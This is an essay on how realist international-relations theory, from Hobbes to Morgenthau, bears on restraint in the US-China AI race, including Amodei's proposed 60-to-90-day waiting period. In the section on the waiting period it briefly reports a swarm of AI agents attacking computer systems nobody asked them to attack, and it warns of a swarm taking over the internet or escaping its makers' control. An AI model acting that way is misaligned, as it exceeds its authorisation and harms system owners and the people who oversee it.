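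Another essay on E-International Relations argues that a sovereign has a domestic reason for restraint abroad. His authority depends on keeping his subjects safe, so he undermines his own right to rule if he endangers them with reckless foreign policy. That seems right, and it would apply to a government that rushed out an AI system likely to harm its own people. But the essay also claims that Hobbes's theory makes preventive war illegitimate, which is much harder to believe because Chapter 13 of *Leviathan* allows people to master others in advance to protect themselves. Elsewhere in the book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, Hobbes describes states trying to "subdue and weaken their neighbors" for the same reason.

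The revisionists have the better case on whether sovereigns have duties, because Hobbes says plainly that the law of nature binds their consciences. He also calls peace and the means to it good, and counts justice and equity among the moral virtues, so it is hard to treat the law of nature as mere advice. But the amoral reading is more convincing on how little those duties require when a state is frightened and cannot check on its rival. Hobbes's morality also rests on self-preservation, and he gives a state that is certain of its own safety much less reason to care what happens to foreigners.

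### Why Hobbes did not propose a world sovereign

Hobbes never suggested that states should set up a sovereign over themselves, though his argument that people escape their misery this way seems to apply to states too. His reason, in chapter 13, is that when kings arm against each other "they uphold thereby the industry of their subjects". A farmer whose king has guns on the frontier can still plant a field and expect to harvest it, which a person with no government cannot do.

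Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, developed this answer. Grewal reports that Bull thought Hobbes's states threaten each other less than individuals do, and so have less reason to attack out of fear. Grewal accepts this but also argues that Hobbes expected a well-ordered state to calm its citizens' passions, so that a world of such states would be peaceful and would need no sovereign above it. He admits that he has to partly reconstruct this argument, because Hobbes implies it more often than he states it. The argument also offers limited comfort about AI, because the United States and China both keep the peace at home fairly well and are still arming against each other.

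Nuclear weapons had already weakened Hobbes's reason, since a nuclear war could kill subjects as well as rulers. Grewal notes that Morgenthau came to support a global state because of this danger. A defender of Hobbes could reply that the nuclear powers have faced each other like Hobbes's gladiators for some eighty years without using these weapons on each other, while most of their subjects have grown richer. On this view, people can live safely under hostile states as long as the states do not fight.

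AI could undermine even that defence. A missile that stays in its silo does little harm to the country that built it, but a very capable AI system might kill people without any government deciding to attack. It might help a small group engineer a disease, or its makers might lose control of it, leaving no human group able to direct or stop it. Hobbes tolerated the gladiators' posture because ordinary life could go on behind it. That reason would no longer hold if preparing for conflict could itself kill subjects everywhere. Grewal's explanation would not support the defence either, because two calm, well-governed states could have such an accident as easily as two aggressive ones.

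Hobbes would not have to call for a world government. Under his second law of nature, people need give up only as much liberty as peace and self-defence require. States might satisfy that law by giving a common body authority over the largest AI training runs while keeping their own armies, courts and taxes. Hobbes also held that nobody can give up the right to resist someone who comes to kill him. A world sovereign with superintelligence could make that right worthless, because nobody would be strong enough to resist.

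## Structural realism and the argument that states have no choice

Structural realists ask what states will do when nobody can protect them, whereas Hobbes was mainly interested in what people owe each other in that position. John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago, the best-known structural realist today, answers that great powers will compete because they have no choice. If that is literally true, there seems little point in telling a government it ought to give up an advantage in AI.

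### How anarchy produces a drive for power

In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Kenneth Waltz traced wars to anarchy rather than to human nature or warlike ideologies. Twenty years later, in *Theory of International Politics*, he compared states to firms in a market, as Craig (2025) explains in *The normative problem of nuclear war*. No law requires a bakery to keep its costs down, but a bakery that lets them rise will lose customers to one that doesn't. Nobody requires states to arm or find allies either, but a state that neglects its defences may find no one comes to help. States therefore rely on themselves. When one becomes threatening, others build up their forces or form alliances against it, which Waltz called balancing.

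Waltz assumed only that states want to survive. He wanted to explain patterns that recur over centuries, or, in his words, "why the range of expected outcomes falls within certain limits". He did not try to explain why a particular government made a particular decision.

Mearsheimer uses more assumptions and reaches a harsher result. In a lecture in Athens, *Why Realism Explains Contemporary Geopolitical Developments Better Than Alternative Theories*, Mearsheimer (2026) listed five:

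1. No authority stands above states.
2. Every state has some ability to attack others.
3. No state can be certain of another state's intentions.
4. Survival is the first goal of every state, because a state that doesn't survive can't pursue any other goal.
5. States are rational, in the sense that they calculate how to reach their goals.

The second assumption makes an attack possible, and the third means no state can rule one out. Mearsheimer, who worked in US Air Force intelligence during the Cold War, recalls that Americans could count Soviet missiles and armoured divisions but never agreed on what Soviet leaders intended. Even a correct judgment of a rival's intentions may be out of date in ten years. States therefore tend to assume the worst, or to ignore intentions and look at what a rival could do. Under the first assumption, a state that guesses wrong has nobody to call for help,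 so states fear each other.

Given the last two assumptions, this fear leads states to seek power. A rational state that puts survival first will seek the safest position it can reach. Mearsheimer thinks that position is regional hegemony, which means being much stronger than every neighbour. The United States has it in the Western Hemisphere, and he says the Chinese would be "out of their mind" not to want it in East Asia. A regional hegemon also tries to stop any other state from dominating another region, so he expects the United States to resist China in East Asia.

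The weakest step in this argument is the move from uncertainty to assuming the worst. Nobody is certain what other people intend, but we usually act on what is likely. Assuming the worst makes sense when precautions have few downsides, but much less sense when they frighten a neighbour into arming. In *War and International Politics*, Mearsheimer (2025) replies that war is so terrible that even a small chance of it is enough to worry people constantly. That is fair, but it applies to every small chance of catastrophe, including any that a state creates by competing.

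AI makes the third assumption more troubling because a rival's AI capabilities are hard to measure. A government that is unsure of both its rival's intentions and its capabilities can more easily imagine the worst.

Mearsheimer's latest major article, *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, covers 226 years of great-power competition. India's World quotes its central claim: "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete". He counts nine great-power wars between 1800 and 1945, then a Cold War in which the United States and the Soviet Union competed hard without fighting directly. He ranks China today as a close second to the United States, with Russia third, and expects the same three great powers to be competing in fifty years.

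Mearsheimer accepts that competing great powers cooperate when their interests coincide and cooperation doesn't weaken their security, as Washington and Moscow did to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He also thinks wars between great powers are unlikely, because modern weapons make them so destructive. So even on his view, the United States and China could agree to some limits on AI while still competing.

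He defines survival more broadly than most people would. A state survives if it keeps its territory, population and resources and still controls its own domestic and foreign policy. Losing a province is therefore a partial failure to survive, but being second in AI is not, as long as the leading state can't use its position to take territory or dictate policy.

### A lead that would end anarchy

Mearsheimer's version of the theory is called offensive realism, because he thinks states have good reason to seek as much power as they can get. In *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, Tinnirello connects it to AI and global hegemony, and thinks states will very likely use AI for war. Rendall and colleagues cite his chapter to support the claim that a decisive advantage from superintelligence could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", meaning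 that one state could make the others obey.

No earlier weapon has ended anarchy among states. After the Cold War, Waltz wrote that nuclear weapons had changed how states protect themselves but "have not altered the anarchic structure of the international political system". Several states acquired the bomb, and each could threaten terrible damage to an attacker, so none of them could rule the rest. A state whose AI could disable its rivals' nuclear forces would no longer be held in check by that threat.

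AI might also remove Mearsheimer's main reason for thinking that no state can dominate the whole world. According to Craig, Mearsheimer holds that global supremacy would be the best protection, but that it has been out of reach because armies are so hard to move and supply across oceans, which he calls the "stopping power of water". Oceans don't stop cyberattacks, so if a state could disarm a distant rival with software, an offensive realist would expect it to try to dominate the whole world instead of one region. The state would still need much more than software to govern a hostile country of a billion people.

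Suppose American officials think China might gain a decisive lead in AI. They can't know what Chinese leaders would do with it, or who those leaders will be in twenty years. If waiting turns out to be a mistake, they may have no chance to catch up and no ally strong enough to help. An offensive realist would therefore expect them to try to get the lead first or to stop China from getting it. Chinese officials can reason the same way about the United States, even if neither government wants to conquer the other.

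In this argument, each side fears the other's lead, and an arrangement that kept both from gaining one would address that fear as well as winning would. Mearsheimer would doubt that either side could trust such an arrangement, but that doubt is about whether they could check each other's compliance, which his five assumptions don't settle. The argument also depends on a decisive lead being possible. If AI only makes armies somewhat more efficient, rivals can balance against the leader as they always have.

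### From "no choice" to "no duty"

One can argue from structural realism that no state has a moral duty to give up a lead in AI. The argument is that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, that states under anarchy cannot give up an advantage that bears on their survival, and that a lead in AI is such an advantage.

Neither Waltz nor Mearsheimer makes this argument. When critics complained in the early 2000s that Waltz's theory left out morality, he answered that including it would be like adding a warning not to fall from high buildings to a theory of gravity. The comparison undermines the use of his theory as an excuse, because gravity explains why a man who steps off a roof hits the ground, but it doesn't force him to step off or make it acceptable for him to push someone else.

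Mearsheimer rejects a similar argument, that because leaders have a moral duty to protect their citizens, whatever they have no choice but to do for the state's survival is just. He objects that this would justify almost any military measure, including the deliberate murder of huge numbers of civilians, and would hide a real conflict between morality and strategy. He writes that states sometimes act in "profoundly unjust ways" because they think their survival leaves them no choice. But if states had no duties in such cases, their acts could not be unjust. So either Mearsheimer doesn't mean "no choice" literally, or he must deny that a duty requires the ability to fulfil it. The first reading is more likely, since he says strategy beats morality "almost every time" the two conflict, which allows for exceptions.

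In his account, leaders have a moral compass and a strategic one. Sometimes the two point the same way, as they did when the United States fought Nazi Germany. In other cases, little is at stake strategically. He thinks the United States should have intervened to stop the Rwandan genocide in 1994, because doing so would have been right and would hardly have affected the balance of power. When the two conflict, leaders follow the strategic one and disguise their choice with moral language. He gives the American alliance with Stalin as an example and calls such cases tragic.

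Some decisions about AI resemble the Rwandan case more than the alliance with Stalin. If American researchers found that a widely used model would help a terrorist make a pathogen, they could warn their Chinese counterparts with little or no loss of American power. Offensive realism gives a government no reason to withhold that warning, so a government that withheld it could hardly use the theory as an excuse.

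#### What "cannot" means

The first premise, that "ought" implies "can", excuses states only if restraint is impossible for them. Mearsheimer makes the weaker claim that a state which strictly obeys international law or just-war theory is likely to put its survival at risk "sooner or later". He is describing a likely danger of restraint, which may be years away, rather than showing that restraint is impossible. Walzer similarly distinguishes what is inevitable from what is merely indispensable to some end.

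If observing a limit would harm a state severely enough, that harm can still matter morally. But this is Hobbes's argument again, and it excuses a state only from limits that really would ruin it.

#### Whether states can hold back

Structural realism does not support the second premise, that states cannot give up an advantage. The market pushes bakeries to cut costs, but a baker can still pay her staff more than her competitors do, and if her bread is good she may stay in business for decades. Rendall (2022) argues in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, against both offensive realists and their opponents, that many different policies are compatible with a state's survival. If he is right, a government that wants its state to survive must avoid the worst policies but can choose among the rest.

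From the 1990s until about 2017, the United States helped China grow rich by trading with it and bringing it into international institutions. This is Mearsheimer's favourite example of bad policy, and it is also a good example of a great power giving up an advantage. Mearsheimer opposed the policy at the time and told Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former US national security adviser, that nobody could know what China would want in twenty or thirty years. The policy was hardly a moral sacrifice, because American leaders believed that a richer China would become a friendly democracy, and American companies made a lot of money. But it shows that a state can strengthen a potential rival for more than two decades and survive, since Mearsheimer still ranks the United States first.

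Mearsheimer could reply that the United States was then the only great power and could survive the mistake. That is probably true. But then his claim is that states can give up an advantage only if they have some safety to spare, and a country well ahead in AI may have some. He calls the United States the most secure great power in world history.

The end of the Cold War is a harder case. Craig points out that the Soviet Union had the world's largest army and a massive nuclear arsenal when it gave up Eastern Europe and stopped competing with the United States. Mearsheimer argues that Soviet leaders did this because they saw that their economy could no longer keep up. A realist might say that the Soviet Union's breakup soon afterwards confirms the danger of giving way. But no foreign army conquered it, and Russia kept a nuclear arsenal that still protects it from conquest. The episode is good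 evidence that a great power can stop competing, but much weaker evidence that doing so is safe.

Mearsheimer also blames leaders for decisions that his theory did not predict. In a 2023 interview, The Singju Post's *Ukraine, Taiwan and The True Cause of War*, he called the decision to bring Ukraine into NATO "irresponsible in the extreme" because of what it did to Ukrainians, and said the West could have avoided the war by backing off. The complaint is partly moral, and it makes sense only if Western leaders could have acted differently. Following Mearsheimer's Chicago colleague Paul Poast, Craig adds that offensive realism should predict Russian aggression whatever NATO does, because Russia wants to dominate its region.

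Mearsheimer answers this in the Athens lecture by saying that every theory leaves things out and that none is right all the time. He and Stephen Walt wrote a book arguing that the Israel lobby pushes American policy away from American strategic interests, and he readily agrees that its argument contradicts his theory, which ignores domestic politics. He also says that policymakers always act on some theory, and that American leaders helped China because they believed liberal theories. But leaders who can defy the pressures of anarchy because of a liberal theory can also defy them because of a moral belief. Mearsheimer may think that would be foolish, but whether it is depends on what would happen next, and a forecast of bad results doesn't prove that leaders have no choice.

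Nuclear war raises the same problem for structural realism. If anarchy makes war between great powers inevitable, then nuclear war is inevitable too, and advising anyone to prevent it is pointless. Craig finds that both Waltz and Mearsheimer gave such advice anyway. Waltz argued that the United States should stop trying to keep Iran from getting the bomb, because he thought an Iranian bomb would make the Middle East more stable. Mearsheimer compared the risk of nuclear war over Ukraine to firing a gun with a hundred chambers and five bullets, and urged Western governments to be far more cautious. Craig thinks they were right to speak up but that their theories gave them no basis for it. Their advice suggests that neither man believed leaders had no choice.

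Karkour (2026) makes a related criticism in *Public intellectual and the prison of theory*. He argues that Mearsheimer derives limits on what states can do from their need to survive, but offers policymakers little moral guidance about the consequences of those limits. An official who accepted everything Mearsheimer says about anarchy would still have to decide how much risk to impose on foreigners for a slightly larger lead in AI.

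### The structural case for restraint

A government that cares only about its own survival might still do better not to seek the largest possible lead. Waltz thought so, and the scholars who agree with him are called defensive realists. They argue that a state that seeks too much power frightens others into allying against it, and ends up less safe than if it had sought less. Napoleon and Hitler both conquered much of Europe, then lost to the coalitions their conquests had provoked.

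Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, argued in a 1978 article that restraint is safest where the security dilemma is mildest. When defence is easier than attack and looks different from it, neighbours can wait and see how a state behaves before they respond. Jervis did not think these conditions always held, but his argument implies that how much states should compete depends on technology and policy as well as anarchy.

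Bismarck is a useful example because Mearsheimer discusses him too. Prussia fought Denmark, Austria and France between 1864 and 1870 and united Germany. Bismarck then stopped expanding and spent the rest of his career building alliances. Defensive realists can say that he understood how Europe would react to a fourth war. He saw where his interests lay even though no world government restrained him.

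Mearsheimer objects that Waltz cannot explain why so many states started great wars, except by calling their leaders reckless. He concludes that defensive realism describes how states ought to behave under anarchy but doesn't explain how they do. Craig finds this criticism devastating. It weakens Waltz's theory as an explanation, and it means that a prudent government cannot count on its rivals to be prudent. But officials deciding what to do about AI need advice, and advice isn't wrong just because people have often ignored it.

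Mearsheimer himself relies on balancing when he discusses wars of extermination. He calls them morally depraved, and adds that they would backfire because almost every other state would unite against the aggressor for fear of being next. He doesn't extend this argument to bids for dominance in general, but other states would presumably be afraid before an extermination began. A country that announced it was about to gain permanent control over all its rivals would give them a strong reason to steal its models, cut off its supplies and pool their own research.

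An offensive realist can answer that balancing takes time, and that a state with superintelligence might win before anyone could organise against it. If so, the coalitions against Napoleon are a poor precedent, because his enemies had years to form them. But the prospect of such a quick win would also make the period before it more dangerous. Mearsheimer thinks states start preventive wars when they expect the balance of power to turn against them, and he says it makes little sense for a state to wait until a threat is about to destroy it. By that reasoning, a country close to a decisive lead in AI should expect its rivals to consider attacking while they still can.

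Waltz thought a state needed only enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack, and that trying to build a war-winning force was a waste. A government that took the same view of AI would have the more modest aim of protecting its nuclear forces, power grids and communications from a rival's AI, and would not try to leave the rival defenceless. That aim would be realistic as long as a weaker AI could defend against a stronger one. If the stronger AI always won, a government would be safe only if it had the lead, and the offensive realists would have the better advice.

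## The ethics of responsibility

Structural realism leaves open how much danger a state may impose on other people to make itself a little safer. Classical realists tried to answer that question. They thought leaders have moral obligations in foreign policy and meet them by carefully weighing the consequences of their decisions and accepting the blame for those consequences. Much of this view came from the German sociologist Max Weber, whose ethics of responsibility requires political leaders to answer for the foreseeable results of their actions, not only their intentions.

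### Weber's two ethics

Weber set out the idea in *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture to students in Munich in January 1919. Germany had just lost the war, revolutionaries had overthrown the monarchy two months earlier, and many young people wanted politics to be pure. Weber described two ways of acting. A person who follows an ethics of conviction, which the standard English translation calls an "ethic of ultimate ends", does what is right and leaves the results to God. A person who follows an ethics of responsibility has to "give an account of the foreseeable results".

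Weber's example of someone who acts from conviction is a syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist. Proof that his action will strengthen his enemies and leave workers more oppressed makes no impression on him. If things go badly, he blames the world, other people's stupidity, or God for making them stupid. The responsible politician expects people to have ordinary failings and has no right to assume that they are good, so he can't blame them for results he could foresee.

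Under an ethic of responsibility, a government that gave up its lead in an AI race because it assumed its rival would do the same would be ignoring people's ordinary failings. But a government that rushed a model into use and caused an accident could not blame its rival for making it hurry. A responsible leader has to take into account the forecast that "somebody else will build it anyway" if it is likely to be true, but she still has to answer for what her own country's system does.

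Weber argued that politics relies on violence and that even responsible politicians often need morally dubious means to achieve good ends, yet no ethics can tell them when the end justifies the means. He mocked people who preach against violence and then call for one last violent act to end all violence. German officers, he recalled, had told their soldiers before every offensive that it would be the last. Aschenbrenner's case for racing has a similar form. He wanted America to race now so that it could slow down later with a comfortable lead. That might work, but the officers' promises are a reason to ask what America would do if its lead never felt comfortable.

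Weber also criticized leaders who want power for its own sake. The work of a mere "power politician", he said, "leads nowhere and is senseless", because power has to serve a cause. By this standard, a leader who wants to win the AI race has to explain what winning is for. But Weber thought the choice of a cause was a matter of faith, and the cause could be national, humanitarian or religious. Under his ethics, leaders are responsible for results, but there is no rule for whose suffering they should count or how much weight to give it.

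Near the end of the lecture, Weber says he suspects that nine out of ten people who profess pure conviction are "windbags". But he is moved by a mature person who feels responsible for consequences and at some point says, "Here I stand; I can do no other", words traditionally attributed to Martin Luther. He now calls the two ethics "supplements" and says that only someone who has both can have a calling for politics.

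Weber's claim that the ethics of conviction and responsibility complement each other is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that they are irreconcilably opposed. He probably meant that no formula can combine them but a person can, by weighing consequences until she reaches something she will not do. Weber doesn't say what those things are, but the passage allows a responsible leader to refuse an advantage even when she knows what she will lose by refusing.

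### Prudence and the people in a state's care

Hans Morgenthau built a similar ethics into a theory of foreign policy in *Politics Among Nations* (1978), first published in 1948. Under the fourth of his six principles of realism, universal moral principles do apply to states, but leaders must filter them through "the concrete circumstances of time and place". An individual may say "let justice be done, even if the world perish" and sacrifice himself, but a state has no right to say it for "those who are in its care". Morgenthau therefore makes prudence the supreme virtue in politics.

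The ethics of responsibility treats a leader as a trustee. A woman may give her own savings to charity, but a trustee who gave away an orphan's savings would be stealing. Morgenthau calls national survival itself a moral principle, so a leader who protects her country is doing her moral duty. But the duty that forbids her to sacrifice her people for justice presumably also forbids her to risk their lives for prestige, just as a trustee may not gamble with the orphan's money.

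Morgenthau judged statesmen by their policies more than their motives. Neville Chamberlain wanted peace, but his appeasement of Hitler helped make the Second World War inevitable. Winston Churchill cared more about personal and national power, but Morgenthau thought his policies were better politically and morally. Morgenthau also quoted Abraham Lincoln, who said that if events proved him wrong, "ten angels swearing I was right would make no difference".

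Lincoln's standard differs from Weber's when a leader is lucky. Suppose officials skip the last eight weeks of tests on an AI model and nothing goes wrong. They would be blameless by Lincoln's standard but at fault by Weber's, because they took a known risk and had no good reason to think it was small. Weber's standard is better for AI, since officials have to choose before they know the outcome, and after a few lucky releases they could wrongly conclude that skipping tests is safe.

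Morgenthau's sixth principle holds that politics has its own standard. A political realist asks how a policy affects the power of the nation, just as an economist asks how it affects wealth. Morgenthau didn't think that was the only question worth asking, and he wrote that a man who was nothing but political "would be a beast" and a man who was nothing but moral "would be a fool".

Two of Morgenthau's examples show what he objected to. When the Soviet Union attacked Finland in 1939, Britain and France based their policy on the legal question of whether the attack broke the rules of the League of Nations. They were ready to join the war on Finland's side, and only Sweden's refusal to let their troops cross its territory kept them from fighting the Soviet Union and Germany at the same time. In the case of China, Morgenthau agreed that the Communist government failed the West's moral tests,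 but he denied that this settled whether the West should deal with it. He thought that depended on the interests and power of both sides.

We can agree with Aschenbrenner that it would be terrible if the Chinese Communist Party alone controlled superintelligence, and also think that the United States should negotiate limits on AI with the party. Morgenthau writes under his fifth principle that nations are subject to the moral law but should not pretend to know that it is on their side. He thought "crusading frenzy" distorts judgment badly enough to destroy nations. People who believe the free world must prevail are especially exposed to that danger because their cause is good.

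### Acts that leaders refuse to consider

Elsewhere in *Politics Among Nations*, Morgenthau argues that states do less to their enemies than they could, and less than they used to. The Republic of Venice planned or attempted about two hundred political assassinations between 1415 and 1525. Modern governments mostly avoid killing each other's leaders in peacetime, and Morgenthau doesn't think expediency fully explains the change.

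His best-known example comes from the Allied conference in Tehran in November 1943. At dinner, Stalin said Germany's military strength depended on about 50,000 officers and technicians, and the Allies should shoot them all after the war. Churchill answered that the British Parliament and public would never tolerate mass executions. When Stalin persisted, Churchill said he would rather be taken into the garden and shot than disgrace his country that way. Roosevelt tried to lighten the mood by suggesting 49,000. Churchill walked out, and Stalin came after him to say he had only been joking.

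Killing the officers might have made another German war less likely, so a leader who thought only about power would at least have considered it. Morgenthau concludes that Churchill refused because of a moral rule. The episode is therefore evidence against the claim that states ignore morality, but it is weak evidence. We know about the conversation mainly from Churchill's memoirs, and nobody had to decide anything that night. Germany also held many British prisoners, which gave Churchill a prudent reason to oppose killing captives, and he was willing to have the top Nazi leaders shot without trial.

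The postwar record is better evidence. Britain and the United States held millions of German soldiers and did not massacre their officers, although Germany could no longer retaliate. But three years before the Tehran dinner, Stalin's secret police had shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners, many of them officers. Some states, but not all, accept this limit even when breaking it might help them.

Churchill's response at Tehran is also hard to reconcile with Morgenthau's own theory. Morgenthau writes that certain moral rules are an absolute barrier, so leaders refuse even to consider some acts. But his fourth principle requires them to judge political acts by their consequences, and a leader who did that consistently would have asked how many future deaths 50,000 executions might prevent. Churchill behaved more like Weber's mature politician, who reaches a point where he can do no other. A leader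 might similarly refuse, without first estimating what her country could gain, to let an AI system design a plague for use against a rival's cities.

### Groups and governments

Reinhold Niebuhr, the American Protestant theologian who influenced Morgenthau, offered a reason why such refusals are rarer in politics than in private life. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), he argued that groups behave more selfishly than the individuals in them. A person can see a neighbour's need and sometimes put it before her own, but a nation knows foreigners only at a distance and is less able to criticise itself.

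Niebuhr thought patriotism makes this worse by turning the unselfishness of individuals into the selfishness of nations. A soldier who dies for his country has given up everything, but his country may have sent him to seize someone else's land. Karp and Zamiska's appeal to engineers depends on the same kind of devotion. An engineer may sincerely give up a well-paid job to build weapons for her country, but her sincerity is no evidence that the country will use them well.

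Niebuhr explained why moral limits often fail to work, but he did not conclude that nations are exempt from moral judgment. His argument implies that appeals to conscience won't be enough, and that a powerful group needs someone outside it who can check what it does.

George Kennan, the American diplomat who devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, came closer to exempting governments from moral constraints. In his 1985 *Foreign Affairs* essay "Morality and Foreign Policy", he wrote that "government is an agent, not a principal". He argued that its first obligation is to the interests of the society it represents, which he listed as military security, the integrity of political life and the well-being of the people. He thought these needs have no moral quality, because every state has them simply by existing. He also thought officials should not use their office to act on the moral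 impulses of some of their citizens.

Kennan objected mainly to Americans lecturing other countries about how to govern themselves. He was stricter about America's own conduct, arguing that regular secret operations didn't suit its character or traditions. He also wanted governments to prioritize preventing a major war and protecting the natural environment.

Because a government acts on behalf of its citizens, it has good reason not to be generous with their money and lives, but this does little to justify harming foreigners. A lawyer works for her client and needn't look for the best deal for the other side, but she may not poison the other side's witness. If Americans have no right to endanger Kenyans for a small gain, they can't acquire that right by electing someone to do it for them. Finishing the tests on a dangerous AI model is much more like refraining from harm than like making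 a gift.

### Moral conduct as a source of power

Yan Xuetong, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua University, thinks moral conduct also makes a leading state stronger. He calls his theory moral realism and sets it out most fully in *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019). Like other realists, he assumes that states compete for power, but he explains their rise and decline mainly by the quality of their political leadership. He draws on Xunzi, a Chinese philosopher of the third century BCE who ranked kinds of rulers.

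For Yan, the best kind of leading state is a humane authority, which keeps its word and follows the rules it asks others to follow. A hegemon is trustworthy towards its allies but applies a double standard to its rivals. A tyranny relies on force, and nobody trusts it. Yan holds that a trustworthy state wins allies and gets other countries to accept its rules, which a state can't do with wealth and weapons alone.

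The people of Melos made a similar argument when they told Athenian envoys that justice is useful to everyone in the long run. The Athenians ignored the argument and destroyed Melos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that they then attacked Sicily, overestimated their strength and eventually lost the war. Their defeat had many causes, so it only weakly supports Yan's argument.

A state with a strong position in AI would gain something by following Yan's advice. It depends on other countries for chips, minerals, researchers and customers, and those countries will be more willing to rely on its systems if it has reported its accidents honestly. But the advice applies only to conduct that others can see, and like Hobbes's reply to the fool, it has much less force for a state that no longer needs allies. Weber's responsible politician, by contrast, has to answer for results whether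 or not anyone finds out.

### A waiting period of 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic made one of the most detailed recent arguments for slowing AI on grounds of consequences (Amodei, 2026). He was alarmed that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The attack did minimal damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the danger.

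In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law to slow AI development. The law would bar companies, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, from using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones, according to the passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

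Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to investors and competition, which push AI companies to keep releasing models. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and he says the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

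A waiting period would gain less time than Amodei wants. Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they do not independently confirm each other.

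Suppose the American government must decide whether to require the wait, and China will not adopt one. Weber and the other classical realists never considered such a case, so applying their ethics to it is an extrapolation. The figures are only illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

The wait makes it one percentage point more likely that China gains a lead it can use to coerce others. Officials judge that such a lead would be as bad for Americans as 2 million deaths, and as bad for people elsewhere as 3 million deaths. The wait also gives researchers time to find faults, which lowers the chance of an AI disaster from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Such a disaster would kill 100 million people, including 4 million Americans, roughly in proportion to their share of the world's population.

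| Effect of the wait | Change in probability | Expected effect, counting only Americans | Expected effect, counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| China gains a coercive lead | up 1 point | equivalent of 20,000 deaths added | equivalent of 50,000 deaths added |
| AI disaster | down 0.2 points | 8,000 deaths avoided | 200,000 deaths avoided |
| Balance | | 12,000 worse | 150,000 better |

Given the same facts and probabilities, a government should require the wait if it counts everyone's lives but not if it counts only American lives. With these figures, waiting is the better choice as long as each foreign life counts for at least a thirteenth of an American one, so a leader can strongly favor her own citizens and still require the wait.

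The moral disagreement over whether harm to foreigners counts affects the decision only if the wait would lower the chance of disaster by between 0.05 and 0.5 percentage points. With a larger reduction, the wait would be worth it for Americans alone, and with a smaller one, it would not be worth it even for the world as a whole.

Plain self-interest ignores harm to people abroad unless it comes back to hurt the state. Kennan's agent might ignore it as well. Weber left the choice of a cause open, so a nationalist leader could claim to follow his ethics while caring only about Germany or America. But it is hard to see how she would be answering for the foreseeable results of her action if she left out the 96 million people abroad whom the disaster would kill. She would be answering for only a small part of what she had done. That is the best reason to think an ethics of responsibility differs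 from self-interest with a longer time horizon.

Amodei counts the effects on the rest of the world on both sides. In a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*, he warns that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger "the United States and the world", because Chinese companies would take risks with safety and China could dominate democracies militarily. He concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, replies that Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it, since he doesn't say which capabilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long. A government would have to answer those questions before it could fill in the first row of the table.

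*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei answers worries about China by saying America has other ways to slow China down and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. If tighter chip controls kept the added risk of a Chinese lead below 0.4 percentage points, the wait would have a net benefit even if only Americans were counted.

Lifland accepts much of Amodei's aim but thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. America's lead is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to get an international agreement. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as America could without losing. He and Amodei both reason from consequences, but they recommend very different policies because they disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe.

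The government also has to decide whose estimates to trust. AI companies know the most about their models but also have a lot of money at stake. Niebuhr's view of groups is a reason not to let them assess themselves. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. These evaluators could not remove the uncertainty, but they would make it harder for a company to choose whichever probability suits it.

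### Denying morality and applying it

In "Moral Skepticism and International Relations" (1984), the philosopher Marshall Cohen objected that realists such as Morgenthau and Kennan switch between denying that morality applies to foreign policy and applying a morality of their own. They reply to criticism of a government for breaking its word by saying that moral standards are out of place between states, but when called cynics they say that leaders have a duty to protect the nation. If moral standards were out of place, that duty would disappear too, so realists who rely on it have to defend it with moral arguments and explain why it should outweigh what a state owes to foreigners.

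Morgenthau's principles give Cohen some support. The fifth is that nations are subject to the moral law, but the sixth is that the political realist "cannot but subordinate" other standards to those of politics. Kennan shifted position in the same way a year after Cohen's article. He denied that a nation's basic needs have any moral quality, but said that a government has an obligation to serve them. An agent's obligation to the person she works for is moral, or at least needs a moral reason behind it.

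Cohen also thought realists attack too simple a picture of morality. If morality consisted of rules without exceptions, such as never lying and never breaking a promise, no government could follow it. But most people accept that we may lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. Statesmen sometimes have to lie too, which shows that the rule against lying has exceptions, but realists still have to explain why a particular lie is one of them.

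Morgenthau rejected the charge of cynicism. Lebow's *The Tragic Vision of Politics* quotes his complaint that a theorist who examines the moral pretensions of the national interest becomes "suspect of being indifferent to all truth and morality". Morgenthau was attacking moralism, the habit of treating one's own country's policy as the will of God, and someone can attack moralism because they take morality seriously. He could add that the sixth principle is about method, and that an economist can leave kindness out of a theory of prices without denying that people should be kind.

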